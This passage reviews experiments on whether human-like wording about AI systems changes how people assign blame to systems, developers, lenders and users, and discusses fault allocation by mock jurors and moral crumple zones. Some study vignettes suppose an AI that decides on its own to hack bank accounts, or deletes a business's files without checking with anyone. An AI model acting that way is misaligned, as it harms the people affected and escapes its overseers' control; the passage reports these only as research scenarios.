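When a discrimination case reaches court, a judge or jury will have to assign percentages of fault, and the act provides no share for the technology. A judge or juror who mainly blames the scoring system will have to decide which company to hold responsible.

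## Experiments on whether human-like wording changes who is held responsible

Critics of human terms make a testable prediction. If our lender writes that the system "considered" two missed payments and "decided" to refuse, applicants should blame the system more, and the lender less, than if the letter gives only the figures. For this to happen, the wording must make the system seem more like a thinking agent, that impression must lead people to blame the system more, and blaming the system more must lead them to blame the lender or the developer less. Defenders of human terms could accept the first two steps but not the third.

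Freire and colleagues say that, in extreme cases, companies could evade blame by pointing to their AI "agents." The experiments test for a smaller effect, a shift in how people rate the parties in a short story they have read.

### Mental-state language in research papers

Researchers in explainable AI do use human-like wording for AI systems. For *Mindful Explanations*, Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023) took 3,533 papers on explainable AI from a corpus of about 12 million papers that ends in April 2020. They listed 30 terms for an AI system, such as "model", "algorithm" and "network", and kept the 12,893 sentences in which one of these was the grammatical subject. They used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to represent the meaning of each term in context, then grouped similar uses with a clustering program. They examined 46 of the resulting 835 groups by hand, including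 the 10 largest and those with the most and the fewest words about the mind.

The researchers found three kinds of mental-state language. Words like "learn" and "predict" are metaphors with an established technical meaning. "Consider", "take into account" and "focus" suggest awareness and have no agreed technical meaning for an AI system. "Make a decision" suggests agency. The lender's letter uses the second kind in "considered" and the third in "decided".

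The researchers picked some of the groups because they contained so many mental words, so the study is better evidence that these usages exist than of how common they are. The papers also predate today's chatbots. Hindennach and colleagues think specialists probably understand from the context that such wording isn't literal. Applicants have much less context, so the researchers tested people outside the field in the second half of the study.

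### Wording and perceived awareness

Hindennach and colleagues adapted a story from an earlier experiment. In the story, an AI system manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co. The system uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, a dry season makes the pollution worse, and many people in the area become seriously ill. Each of the 199 participants read one of five versions, chosen at random, so about 40 people read each version.

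| Version | What the story adds about the system |
| --- | --- |
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Mental-state language | The model "can make decisions" and "considers" the pollution |
| Technical language | The model takes in agricultural data and calculates which fertiliser maximises yield, and the information about pollution influences its output |
| Robot that knows | Jarvis, a robot that makes its own decisions, knows about the pollution |
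| Robot that doesn't know | Jarvis makes its own decisions but doesn't know about the pollution |

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how aware the system was of the potential outcome and how responsible it was for what happened. The analysis treats the seven answers as sections of one continuous scale and reports differences in units of that scale's standard deviation.

Compared with no explanation, mental-state language raised perceived awareness by 0.84 standard deviations (95% interval 0.41 to 1.28), and technical language raised it by 0.23 (−0.20 to 0.67). A lender choosing between the two kinds of letter would care most about the difference between these effects, 0.61. The paper gives no interval for this difference, but its standard errors suggest a range of roughly 0.2 to 1.0, so the difference is probably real.

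The meaning of this difference is less clear. People read in the story that the model considers the pollution, then answer whether the model was aware of the potential outcome. Those who answer yes may simply be repeating what they read. The two explanations also differ in more than their verbs, because only the technical one mentions that the system was looking for the highest yield. The researchers also excluded about a third of the people they recruited, because they failed attention checks, gave the same answer throughout or left important questions blank.

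The versions with Jarvis show that people take knowledge into account when they assign responsibility. Participants who read that the robot didn't know about the pollution rated its awareness 2.70 standard deviations lower, and its responsibility 0.81 standard deviations lower (interval 0.27 to 1.34), than those who read that it did. But these stories differ in whether the robot knew, which is a much larger change than replacing "considered" with "used" in a letter about the same calculation.

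### Perceived minds and blame for the system

When Hindennach and colleagues varied only the explanation, blame hardly changed. People who had read the mental-state explanation first rated the system's responsibility 0.18 standard deviations higher than people who had read no explanation, with an interval of −0.38 to 0.72. The researchers had predicted an increase and accept that the data don't support one, though the interval is wide enough that a moderate increase remains possible.

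*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used much stronger cues and did find an increase. In the first study, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one story, an AI system labels photographs of African Americans as gorillas. In another, an AI system puts people of high social status first in line for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants rated how much of a mind they thought the system had, then divided up the responsibility. On average, they gave the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%.

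People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the responsibility. Each extra point on the seven-point mind scale was associated with another 3.8 percentage points (interval 2.8 to 4.9). This is a correlation, so the effect might run the other way. People who already blame an AI system may credit it with a mind to make sense of their reaction.

Joo therefore ran two experiments. In Study 2, with 163 participants, one group read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking, coffee and Star Wars and has a dog. The other group read about an AI with no name or hobbies. The group that read about Tay rated the AI's fault at 3.03 out of 7, compared with 2.36 in the other group. In Study 3, 101 participants read about an AI that repeatedly showed a violent cartoon to a three-year-old. One group also read that the AI was called Tony, was a fun-loving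 guitar player, had "situational awareness" and could "make intentional decisions". That group gave the AI 10.2% of the responsibility, and the other group gave it 5.8%.

The result of Study 3 is weaker than that of Study 2. Joo used a one-tailed test, which detects a difference only in the predicted direction, and obtained a p-value of 0.04. The more usual two-tailed test would give a value between 0.08 and 0.09, above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

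Neither experiment isolates the effect of wording. Tay has a sex, a height and a pet as well as a name, and Tay "determined" who got the vaccine, whereas the program in the other version "was used to determine" it. Describing Tony as having awareness and intentions makes a claim about what the system can do. Lenders are unlikely to give a scoring system personal details like Tay's, so these results are more relevant to Clara, the assistant with the warm voice, than to a letter that uses the word "considered". Even with all these cues, the average mind rating in Study 2 rose only from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7.

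People can also blame a machine less when they see it as having a mind. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 young Japanese adults play a ten-round game for money against a woman, a small robot and a computer. In each round, the player and the opponent separately chose whether to ask for more or give way. If only one asked for more, that one received 100 yen and the other received 20. If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither received anything.

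All three partners asked for more six times and gave way four times, in random order. The researchers had falsely told the players that earlier participants earned 500 yen on average, so that every player would feel they had done badly. Players then rated how responsible they and their partner were for the poor result.

The kind of partner made no significant difference to how much responsibility players assigned it. The average rating was 3.42 out of 7 for the woman, 3.02 for the robot and 3.10 for the computer. But players who credited the robot with more capacity to feel held it more responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of 0.34), and those who credited it with more capacity to think and plan held it less responsible (−0.43). Neither correlation was significant for the computer.

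In Joo's first study, both kinds of mind perception were associated with holding the AI more responsible. The difference may come from the game, in which it was unclear who had caused the poor result. Kawai and colleagues suggest that players who thought the robot was intelligent may have concluded that the mistakes were their own. A loan officer who trusts the scoring system might similarly assume that an odd score came from a typing error. In Joo's stories, the AI had clearly done something wrong and the reader had no part in it.

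The robot study was small, players had a few hundred yen at stake, and its findings about minds are correlational. The robot nodded and promised to do its best, while the computer neither moved nor spoke, so the two differed in body and behaviour as well as words. Players also had no way to blame the robot's maker.

Even a correlation between perceiving a mind in AI and blaming it doesn't always appear. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found correlations of only 0.11 and 0.12 between mind perception and the fault mock jurors gave an AI system, with intervals that include zero. However, the jurors rated the minds of AI systems they used in daily life, not the ones in the cases.

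### Blame for the developer and the company

Accountability depends more on how much responsibility is assigned to the people behind the system. After the first ratings in the fertiliser experiment, Hindennach and colleagues told all participants that the AI experts who had created the system knew about the side effects. Participants then rated the experts' responsibility and rated the system's again. The table shows sums of the published coefficients for three versions of the story, where zero is the first rating of the system by people who had read no explanation.

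| Version | System, first rating | Experts | System, second rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 0 | 1.44 | −0.43 |
| Mental-state language | 0.18 | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Technical language | −0.01 | 1.83 | −0.37 |

People in the first and third rows lowered their rating of the system after considering the experts, but people in the second row didn't. The paper's abstract calls this a "responsibility-concealing effect" of mental-state language.

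The evidence is less certain than the abstract suggests. Compared with no explanation, mental-state language changed the gap between the experts and the system's first rating by −0.54 (interval −1.21 to 0.11) and the movement from the system's first rating to its second by +0.46 (interval −0.17 to 1.08). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no concealment. Even the drop of 0.43 in the no-explanation group has an interval that just includes zero (−0.87 to 0.02).

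A comparison that the paper doesn't report looks stronger. People who read the technical version rated the experts 1.84 above the system's first rating, while those who read the mental-state version rated them only 0.90 above it. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range of about 0.2 to 1.6 for this difference of 0.94. Enough comparisons will produce a large difference by chance, so this result is mainly a reason to repeat the experiment with more people. Part of the difference also comes from the technical version raising the experts' responsibility rating, perhaps because it mentions a goal, maximum yield, that somebody must have set.

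All three groups held the experts more responsible than the system. The questionnaire had no questions about Shill & Co., which deployed the system and sells the potatoes. In the loan case, that would be like asking applicants about the software firm but not the lender.

Joo did ask about the company. In Study 1, each extra point of perceived mind went with 2.95 percentage points less responsibility for the company (interval 1.58 to 4.34). The programmer's and the government's shares showed no significant change. (The paper also breaks down the company's result by type of mind perception, but there it repeats the figures it gave for the AI, which looks like a copying error.)

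Describing the AI in more human-like terms was followed by less blame for the company in one experiment but not in the other. Study 3's participants assigned the company 23.2% of the blame when the AI was named Tony and 29.5% when it had no name. The one-tailed p-value was 0.045, which would be nearly 0.09 in a two-tailed test. In Study 2, the company's fault rating rose slightly, from 5.63 to 6.04 out of 7, though this difference could easily be chance.

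The way Joo measured blame may explain the disagreement. In Studies 1 and 3, participants divided 100% of the blame between the parties, while in Study 2 they rated each party separately. Suppose our applicant blames the lender 6 out of 7 and the scoring system 2 out of 7. The lender's share of the blame is then 75% and the system's is 25%. If a letter signed by Clara raises the system's rating to 3, the lender's share drops to 67%, even though the applicant still blames the lender 6 out of 7.

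A fall in a company's share of the blame is therefore weak evidence that people hold it less responsible. The fall could still matter when a decision-maker has to divide a fixed amount, such as damages. Joo recommends caution because the results depend so much on the measure, and notes that the AI always received less blame than the company, even when the AI had a name and hobbies.

### The reasons an explanation gives

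In their 2022 paper, Lima and colleagues argued that a system that seems to give reasons can look like a fitting target of blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested whether giving any explanation changes blame, using 1,153 people in three experiments. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI system, its developer and its "user" deserved. The user in these stories is the company or hospital that relies on the system, so it corresponds to our lender, not the loan officer.

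In the first experiment, 209 participants read about an AI system at a technology firm that rejects Taylor, a junior software developer. One group read no explanation, another read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and the third read that the system rejected her because she is a woman.

The second experiment, with 406 participants, used a story in which Taylor goes to hospital with symptoms of a heart attack and an AI system classifies her as non-critical. The system either gives no reason or attributes the classification to her lack of pre-existing conditions or to her being a woman. After an eight-hour wait, she either receives medication or dies of a heart attack. The third experiment, with 538 participants, added stories about kidney failure and racial discrimination, including a reason that doctors could lawfully use.

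Adding an ordinary explanation didn't change how much people blamed the system, the developer or the organisation using it, either in the separate experiments or when Lima and colleagues combined them. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer most clearly, accounting for about 17% of the variation in blame in the first experiment and 6 to 7% in the others. It increased blame for the organisation by less, and blame for the system hardly changed, even when the stated reason was openly sexist. Whether Taylor died had its largest effect on blame for the hospital.

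These results concern the effect of explanations and don't settle whether human-like wording matters. In every version, the AI system makes the decision about Taylor, and any explanation comes from the system in simple language. No participant read that the firm had used a scoring tool and set the threshold. The experiments therefore compare giving a reason with giving none, and an acceptable reason with an unacceptable one, but they don't compare "the system decided" with "we scored". The results count equally against the idea that a simple explanation is enough to make people blame the system and the hope that an explanation alone will direct people to whoever is responsible.

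For our lender, the content of the reason is likely to matter more than the verb. If the model deducted points for time spent in hospital and the lender disclosed this in a letter, applicants would probably be angrier with the lender whether the letter said the system "considered" the stay or "subtracted" points for it. Lima and colleagues worry that developers could choose explanations that hide such a reason. Hiding it would protect a company much more than using a verb like "considered".

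How much participants blamed the system depended mostly on what they already thought about blaming machines. Lima and colleagues coded the reasons people gave for their ratings. People who stressed the machine's role in the decision, or said outright that it was to blame, blamed it 1.77 points more on the seven-point scale than others did. People who rejected the idea of blaming software blamed it 1.36 points less.

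Blame for the system didn't replace blame for the developer. The people who stressed the machine's role also blamed the developer 0.33 points more. Those who rejected the idea of blaming software blamed the developer slightly less, though that difference wasn't quite significant. These are correlations, but they are consistent with Joo's Study 2, which also let people rate each party separately.

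The third experiment suggests that a single sentence can have little effect on how autonomous a system seems. To make the system seem more autonomous, the researchers told some participants that it had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, but this had too little effect for them to use in their analysis.

The explanations in all three experiments were about a sentence long, and the participants read about someone else. A person who has just lost a job or been denied a loan might react differently.

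### Reading about language models

Another experiment changed only the wording of articles about recommendation systems and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave each participant seven or eight pages from three published articles and asked about AI before and after the reading. They analysed answers from 815 people in the United States.

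For each technology, the researchers edited the articles into a version with human terms and a version without. In the second version, they replaced mental verbs with more technical ones and changed sentences in which the system acts into sentences in which people use it. A statement in one article that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" refers instead to "the mechanisms behind them" in the second version. The first version describes recommendation systems as "smart engines" that make predictions, and the second describes them as sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions. The second version therefore also names the responsible party, as critics recommend.

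To measure responsibility, Hou and colleagues described small and large harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible. They did this for six cases before reading and six different ones afterwards.

The wording made no visible difference to the average rankings, which moved by about a tenth of a place at most in the four groups. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on any of the three parties' rankings. For language models alone, they favoured no effect on the developer's ranking and were inconclusive about the user's and the system's.

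The null result would be more convincing if another treatment had changed these rankings. A fifth group read alarming articles about the dangers of AI, and their opinion of its effect on society fell sharply, but their rankings of users and developers barely changed. For the ranking of users, the data were 4.8 times more likely if there was no change than if there was one. For developers, they were 3.3 times more likely. Perhaps people decide who is responsible from the facts of each case, such as whether the user checked the output, so general articles about AI don't affect their judgment. The rankings may also be too coarse to show a small shift, and they can't show one between developer and deployer because they treat the two as one party.

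Participants also judged incidents unrelated to the articles. The wording might have more influence on a refused applicant reading a letter about their own case.

Placani suggests that words like "think" can affect people unconsciously. The study did not detect such an effect after participants read several pages of these words in one sitting. Reading about language models in human terms also didn't make participants describe a chatbot in more human terms. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that years of such language could have an effect.

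An earlier study of trust, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), similarly found that people were no more likely to prefer a product when its description used human terms. The wording combined with the kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording alone. The study was exploratory and didn't measure blame.

A system's actions may affect who people blame more than a writer's description of the system does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed an AI system more than its user in a scenario where the user asks the system to make money and it chooses to hack bank accounts.

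### Which effects are secure

The experiments differ so much in what they changed and measured that their results are hard to combine.

| Study | What varied | How people assigned responsibility | System | Company or developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindennach and colleagues | Type of explanation | Separate ratings | No clear change at first | Experts possibly less responsible |
| Joo, Study 1 | Nothing (correlation) | Shares of 100% | More with perceived mind | Company's share smaller |
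| Joo, Study 2 | Name, hobbies and verbs | Separate ratings | More | No significant change |
| Joo, Study 3 | Name, hobby and stated abilities | Shares of 100% | More, on a one-tailed test | Company's share smaller, on a one-tailed test |
| Kawai and colleagues | Human, robot or computer partner | Separate ratings of partner and self | No significant difference | Not measured |
| Lima and colleagues | Presence and content of a reason | Separate ratings | Little change | More for a discriminatory reason |
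| Hou and colleagues | Wording of general articles | Rankings | No effect when combined | No effect when combined |

The best-supported effect of wording is on how people perceive the system. People who read that a system "considers" something rate it as more aware, and giving it a name and a personality makes it seem to have more of a mind. A discriminatory reason reliably increases blame for the developer, since Lima and colleagues found this three times in two settings. People probably still hold developers and companies responsible when they also blame the system.

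The evidence that human-like wording increases blame for the system is weaker. Joo found an increase when the AI was given a whole personality, but Hindennach and colleagues found none when they changed an explanation, and neither did Hou and colleagues when they changed the language of an article.

The claim that mental-state language takes blame away from the company has the weakest support. It rests on a correlation, an experiment with a borderline result in which people had to divide a fixed total, and a fertiliser study whose main intervals include zero. The evidence doesn't rule the effect out, because no experiment here compared how much refused applicants blamed the lender after reading letters that differed only in their verbs.

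## Who is blamed when the system cannot be

A lender that automates its decisions chooses how much to leave to the system as well as how to word its letters. Our lender's formula applies a rule that people wrote in full. The lender could instead tell an AI agent to reduce losses from bad loans, and the agent might refuse everyone in a certain postcode. In experiments, how much a system decides for itself has affected blame much more clearly than mental-state language has. When a system decides more for itself, some people blame the system, but no court can make it pay, so they have to hold someone else responsible.

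### When the system chooses the means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five studies by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado. Participants read that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. They rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

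In the first study, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI works out for itself that hacking is the best way. The 50 participants gave mean blame ratings of 78 to the AI and 45 to Brown.

Carro and Lagnado then varied how much Brown left to the AI, with about 160 new participants. In one version he tells it to get the money by breaking into the bank's accounts, so he sets both the goal and the means. Average blame was 47 for the AI and 87 for Brown. In another version he sets only the goal, as in the first study, and the ratings were 74 for the AI and 50 for Brown. In the last version the AI chooses the goal as well, because it infers from Brown's talk about his political plans that money would give it influence. The ratings barely changed (73 and 49). People seem to care much more about who chose the illegal means than about who first wanted the money.

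Brown's ratings are easy to explain without mentioning autonomy, since ordering a crime is worse than asking for money. The AI's ratings are more informative because it broke into the same accounts in both versions, yet people blamed it 27 points less when it was following instructions. But the wording also differs. The AI that chooses the means "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously", whereas the AI that follows instructions just finds security flaws and transfers funds. Carro and Lagnado therefore didn't vary autonomy and mental-state language separately. Autonomy is the likelier cause, because blame changed little or not at all in experiments that varied only the wording. Separating the two would require testing a story in which the AI follows instructions but is described as "deciding" things.

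In the third study, 160 people read the first two of these versions with the roles reversed, so that the AI gives the instruction and Brown does the hacking. The table combines the mean blame ratings from both studies.

| Story | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown orders the hack and the AI obeys | Brown 87 | AI 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI decides to hack | Brown 50 | AI 74 |
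| The AI orders the hack and Brown obeys | AI 57 | Brown 87 |
| The AI asks for money and Brown decides to hack | AI 26 | Brown 94 |

Participants blamed a human more than an AI for doing the same thing. Following orders largely excused the AI but hardly excused the human. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people assume a human is free to refuse.

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer has found in testing that the system can suggest attacks on banks, and has released it anyway to beat competitors. Mean blame was 88 for Brown, 78 for the developer and 49 for the AI. In the version where the AI chooses the means, the developer has done too little security testing and Brown has gone grocery shopping, leaving the AI unsupervised. Blame was then about 82 for the developer, 68 for the AI and 36 for Brown. (The paper's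 discussion describes the AI as significantly more blameworthy here, but the averages point to the developer, so this is probably a slip.)

People who read that an AI had chosen to commit a crime still blamed its developer heavily. Adding the developer also lowered Brown's rating from 50 to 36, even though the new story made him more careless. The AI's rating changed much less. Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap. The results do show that people readily find a human to blame. But Matthias asked whether it would be fair to blame anyone for harm that nobody could have predicted, whereas the developer in these stories had ignored a warning or skipped a test.

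The last study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, mean blame was 79 for the tool, 70 for the language model and 28 for Brown, compared with 50 for Brown in the story with a single AI. Participants rated each party separately, so they could have blamed both components without blaming Brown less. The 22-point drop is large, but it comes from comparing people recruited for different studies, as do the comparisons involving the swapped roles and the developer. This makes it weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups. An organisation might attract less blame by describing its system as a chain of several tools.

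If people judged our lender as they judged Brown, they would judge it more harshly for writing a rule against a postcode than for telling an agent to reduce losses and letting the agent find the postcode. The lender that used the agent may deserve just as much criticism, because it chose to let the agent decide how to reduce losses and could have checked what it was doing. But Brown was a member of the public using a general-purpose assistant, and none of the five stories includes an organisation that uses a system to make decisions about other people. The developer's high ratings suggest that people expect more of a company.

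### Autonomy or the appearance of a mind

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most relevant evidence on autonomy. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. One member is always human, and the other is either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation finds the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members, with 100 meaning that the human was wholly responsible.

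The human received 41 to 55 points when paired with a colleague and 48 to 65 when paired with an AI. The increase ranged from 7 to about 14 points and appeared even when participants had to imagine being the human in the team. Nobody knew which member had made the mistake.

In one experiment, participants also rated the human member as far more autonomous than the AI but only slightly more autonomous than a colleague. This difference accounted statistically for a little under half of the shift in responsibility. In another experiment, participants rated the AI's mental abilities well below a colleague's, but these ratings didn't predict how they divided responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the result depends on how autonomous a system seems rather than on whether it seems to have a mind.

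That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. No single experiment measured both autonomy and mind, so none compared the two explanations directly. Participants rated autonomy after responsibility, on the same kind of slider, so some may have adjusted one answer to match the other. They rated mind on a different scale. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister their analyses.

Their results are compatible with those of Carro and Lagnado. People blame an AI heavily when they read that it chose the means by itself, but blame the human working with it when they assume that the AI works within narrow limits. A loan officer may therefore attract more blame when working with a scoring system than when working with a colleague. The sliders also gave participants no way to blame the bank that paired the officer with the system.

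However, perceived control doesn't always shift blame to the system. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people to oversee an automated system while an AI limited how they could intervene, giving each group six, four, two or only one option. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI and its developer.

Labels may also matter more at work than they do in a short explanation. In one experiment, roughly 1,200 managers and executives had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the groups differed only in who had supposedly written the documents. One group read that it was an AI tool, and another that it was an AI employee named ALEX-3. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the "employee"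 label reduced the accountability assigned to individuals by 9 percentage points and raised the AI's by 8. Managers also found 18% fewer errors. Unlike a verb such as "considered", "employee" gives the system a job and suggests that somebody can delegate to it. The drop in errors found is probably the most worrying result, because it means the label affected how well managers reviewed the documents as well as whom they held accountable.

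### Where blame goes when jurors can't leave it with the system

None of these participants had to decide who would pay. Nguyen and colleagues, in their experiment with 199 mock jurors, asked them to do something much closer to that. Each juror judged two of four stories about generative AI:

- A scammer clones a woman's voice from her TikTok videos to fake her kidnapping, and her husband doesn't check.
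- A man with kidney problems follows an AI-written diet plan that a friend gave him.
- An editor gives an unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it.
- An AI system deletes a business's files after the man in charge of the server has ignored two emails recommending backups.

Nguyen and colleagues had jurors divide 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then told the jurors that the system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

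Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. Mind perception was at most weakly related to whether they did, and some jurors pointed to the system's independence instead. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost files because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame its deployer separately. Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete the files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to.

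Blame leakage occurs when jurors who blamed the AI system later shift that blame to the victim or the user rather than the deployer. To measure it, Nguyen and colleagues had to specify where the blame should have gone, which they did in two ways.

Their absolute reference gives the deployer the AI's whole share and leaves the other shares alone. If *a* is the share the AI had at first, then

absolute leakage = change in victim's share + change in user's share = *a* − change in deployer's share

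Their proportional reference removes the AI and scales up everyone else's share until the total is 100 again:

reference share = 100 × first share ÷ (100 − *a*)

proportional leakage = (victim's new share − reference share) + (user's new share − reference share)

Three jurors happened to start with the same allocation for the leaked manuscript. They gave 10% to the victim (the author), 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user (the editor) and 15% to the AI. One of them then changed the shares to those in the last row.

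| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First allocation | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Absolute reference | 10 | 40 + 15 = 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional reference | 10 ÷ 0.85 = 11.8 | 40 ÷ 0.85 = 47.1 | 35 ÷ 0.85 = 41.2 | – |
| This juror's second allocation | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

This juror leaked 25 points against the absolute reference, 15 to the author and 10 to the editor, and about 17 against the proportional reference, about 13 to the author and 4 to the editor. The deployer ended with less blame than it started with, although the juror had learned only that the AI couldn't bear any.

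The other two jurors each matched one reference. One gave the deployer the AI's full 15%. The other chose 12, 47 and 41, the proportional reference rounded to whole numbers, explaining that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". That juror leaked 8 points by the absolute measure and none by the proportional measure.

Across the experiment, jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 allocations. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the stricter, proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). This total excludes two allocations in which the AI had received all the fault. Both counts ignore very small changes.

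These differences affect how much money the author gets. Suppose the leak cost the author $100,000, the court deducts the author's own share, and each defendant owes only its share. Under the absolute reference, the author is due $90,000, including $55,000 from the deployer. Under the juror's second allocation, the author is due $75,000, including $30,000 from the deployer. If the editor has no money, the author receives $55,000 in the first case and $30,000 in the second.

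### Choosing a reference is a moral decision

No experiment can establish which reference is right, because the choice depends on whom the AI's conduct is attributed to. The absolute reference attributes it to the deployer, as courts attribute employees' conduct to their employer under vicarious liability. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%.

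The proportional reference treats the AI as a separate wrongdoer who can't pay. In a Californian case with an insolvent party, the two remaining defendants bore 10% and 40% of the fault, so the court divided the whole loss between them in the same ratio, 20% to 80%. An equal split is also possible and would give 15, 45 and 40 in the manuscript's example. Nguyen and colleagues prefer proportional scaling because American courts use it far more often for parties who can't pay, but they don't commit to the view that the deployer should absorb everything.

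The absolute reference seems fairer in most cases where a company has deployed a system. The author of the leaked manuscript didn't choose the system, test it or profit from it. Removing the AI from the list doesn't change what the author did, yet the proportional reference raises the author's share from 10% to almost 12%.

The absolute measure is less convincing when the deployer played no part in causing the harm. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the kidnapping and diet stories this way, and those two stories account for 25 of the 97 allocations that blamed the AI. Jurors who refused to charge the deployer in them may have been right, but the absolute measure would still count their refusal as leakage. So 73% is probably too high an estimate of how often jurors let a deployer off unfairly, while 27% is probably too low because it excludes any increase in the victim's share that keeps the proportions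 the same.

No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, either, so some of the shift in fault may come from jurors changing their minds for other reasons. But their second allocations were far from random. When jurors thought one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with the 58% that shuffling the shares would have produced.

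As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues suggest making negligent deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect everything the two owe from whichever can pay. The author in the example could then recover the full $75,000 from the deployer. The rule wouldn't restore the $15,000 that the author lost when the juror raised the author's own share of the blame.

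Under some rules, a small change in fault can cause a large change in what somebody pays, and one objection is that jurors who knew about such a rule might invent some fault for a rich company. In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues explained one of four such rules to some of the jurors. Those jurors moved a share of fault across the rule's threshold in only 10 of 258 allocations, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't read about a rule. One juror who had read about a rule raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly the 51% it required, and justified the change with an assumption about what the company had promised.

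### Moral crumple zones

In the manuscript story, the user was an editor. When a bank or an airline automates its work, the user is typically an employee, who can also be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having limited control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

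One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, and the indirect reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. The managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with the pipe where the accident began. News coverage still focused on human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

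In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the two junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped, so each time the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

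Elish argues that pilots are blamed partly because of how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the software has by definition done its job, and only the pilot can have failed. For this reason Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from an ordinary scapegoat, which a company has to pick. A moral crumple zone can result from how people design and regulate a system, even if nobody intends it.

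In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

Elish chose these three cases because they illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. Elish also acknowledges that the operators made serious mistakes. A counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display showed that no dose had been delivered when one had, and the public blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and that the accidents became widely known only after months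 of investigation. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when they could see that something was wrong and the public wants an answer quickly.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" differently from Elish. It argues that when rules describe AI agents as things that "decide", accountability passes to the agent, a subject that doesn't exist. In Elish's cases, accountability falls on a real person, who may lose a job or face prosecution.

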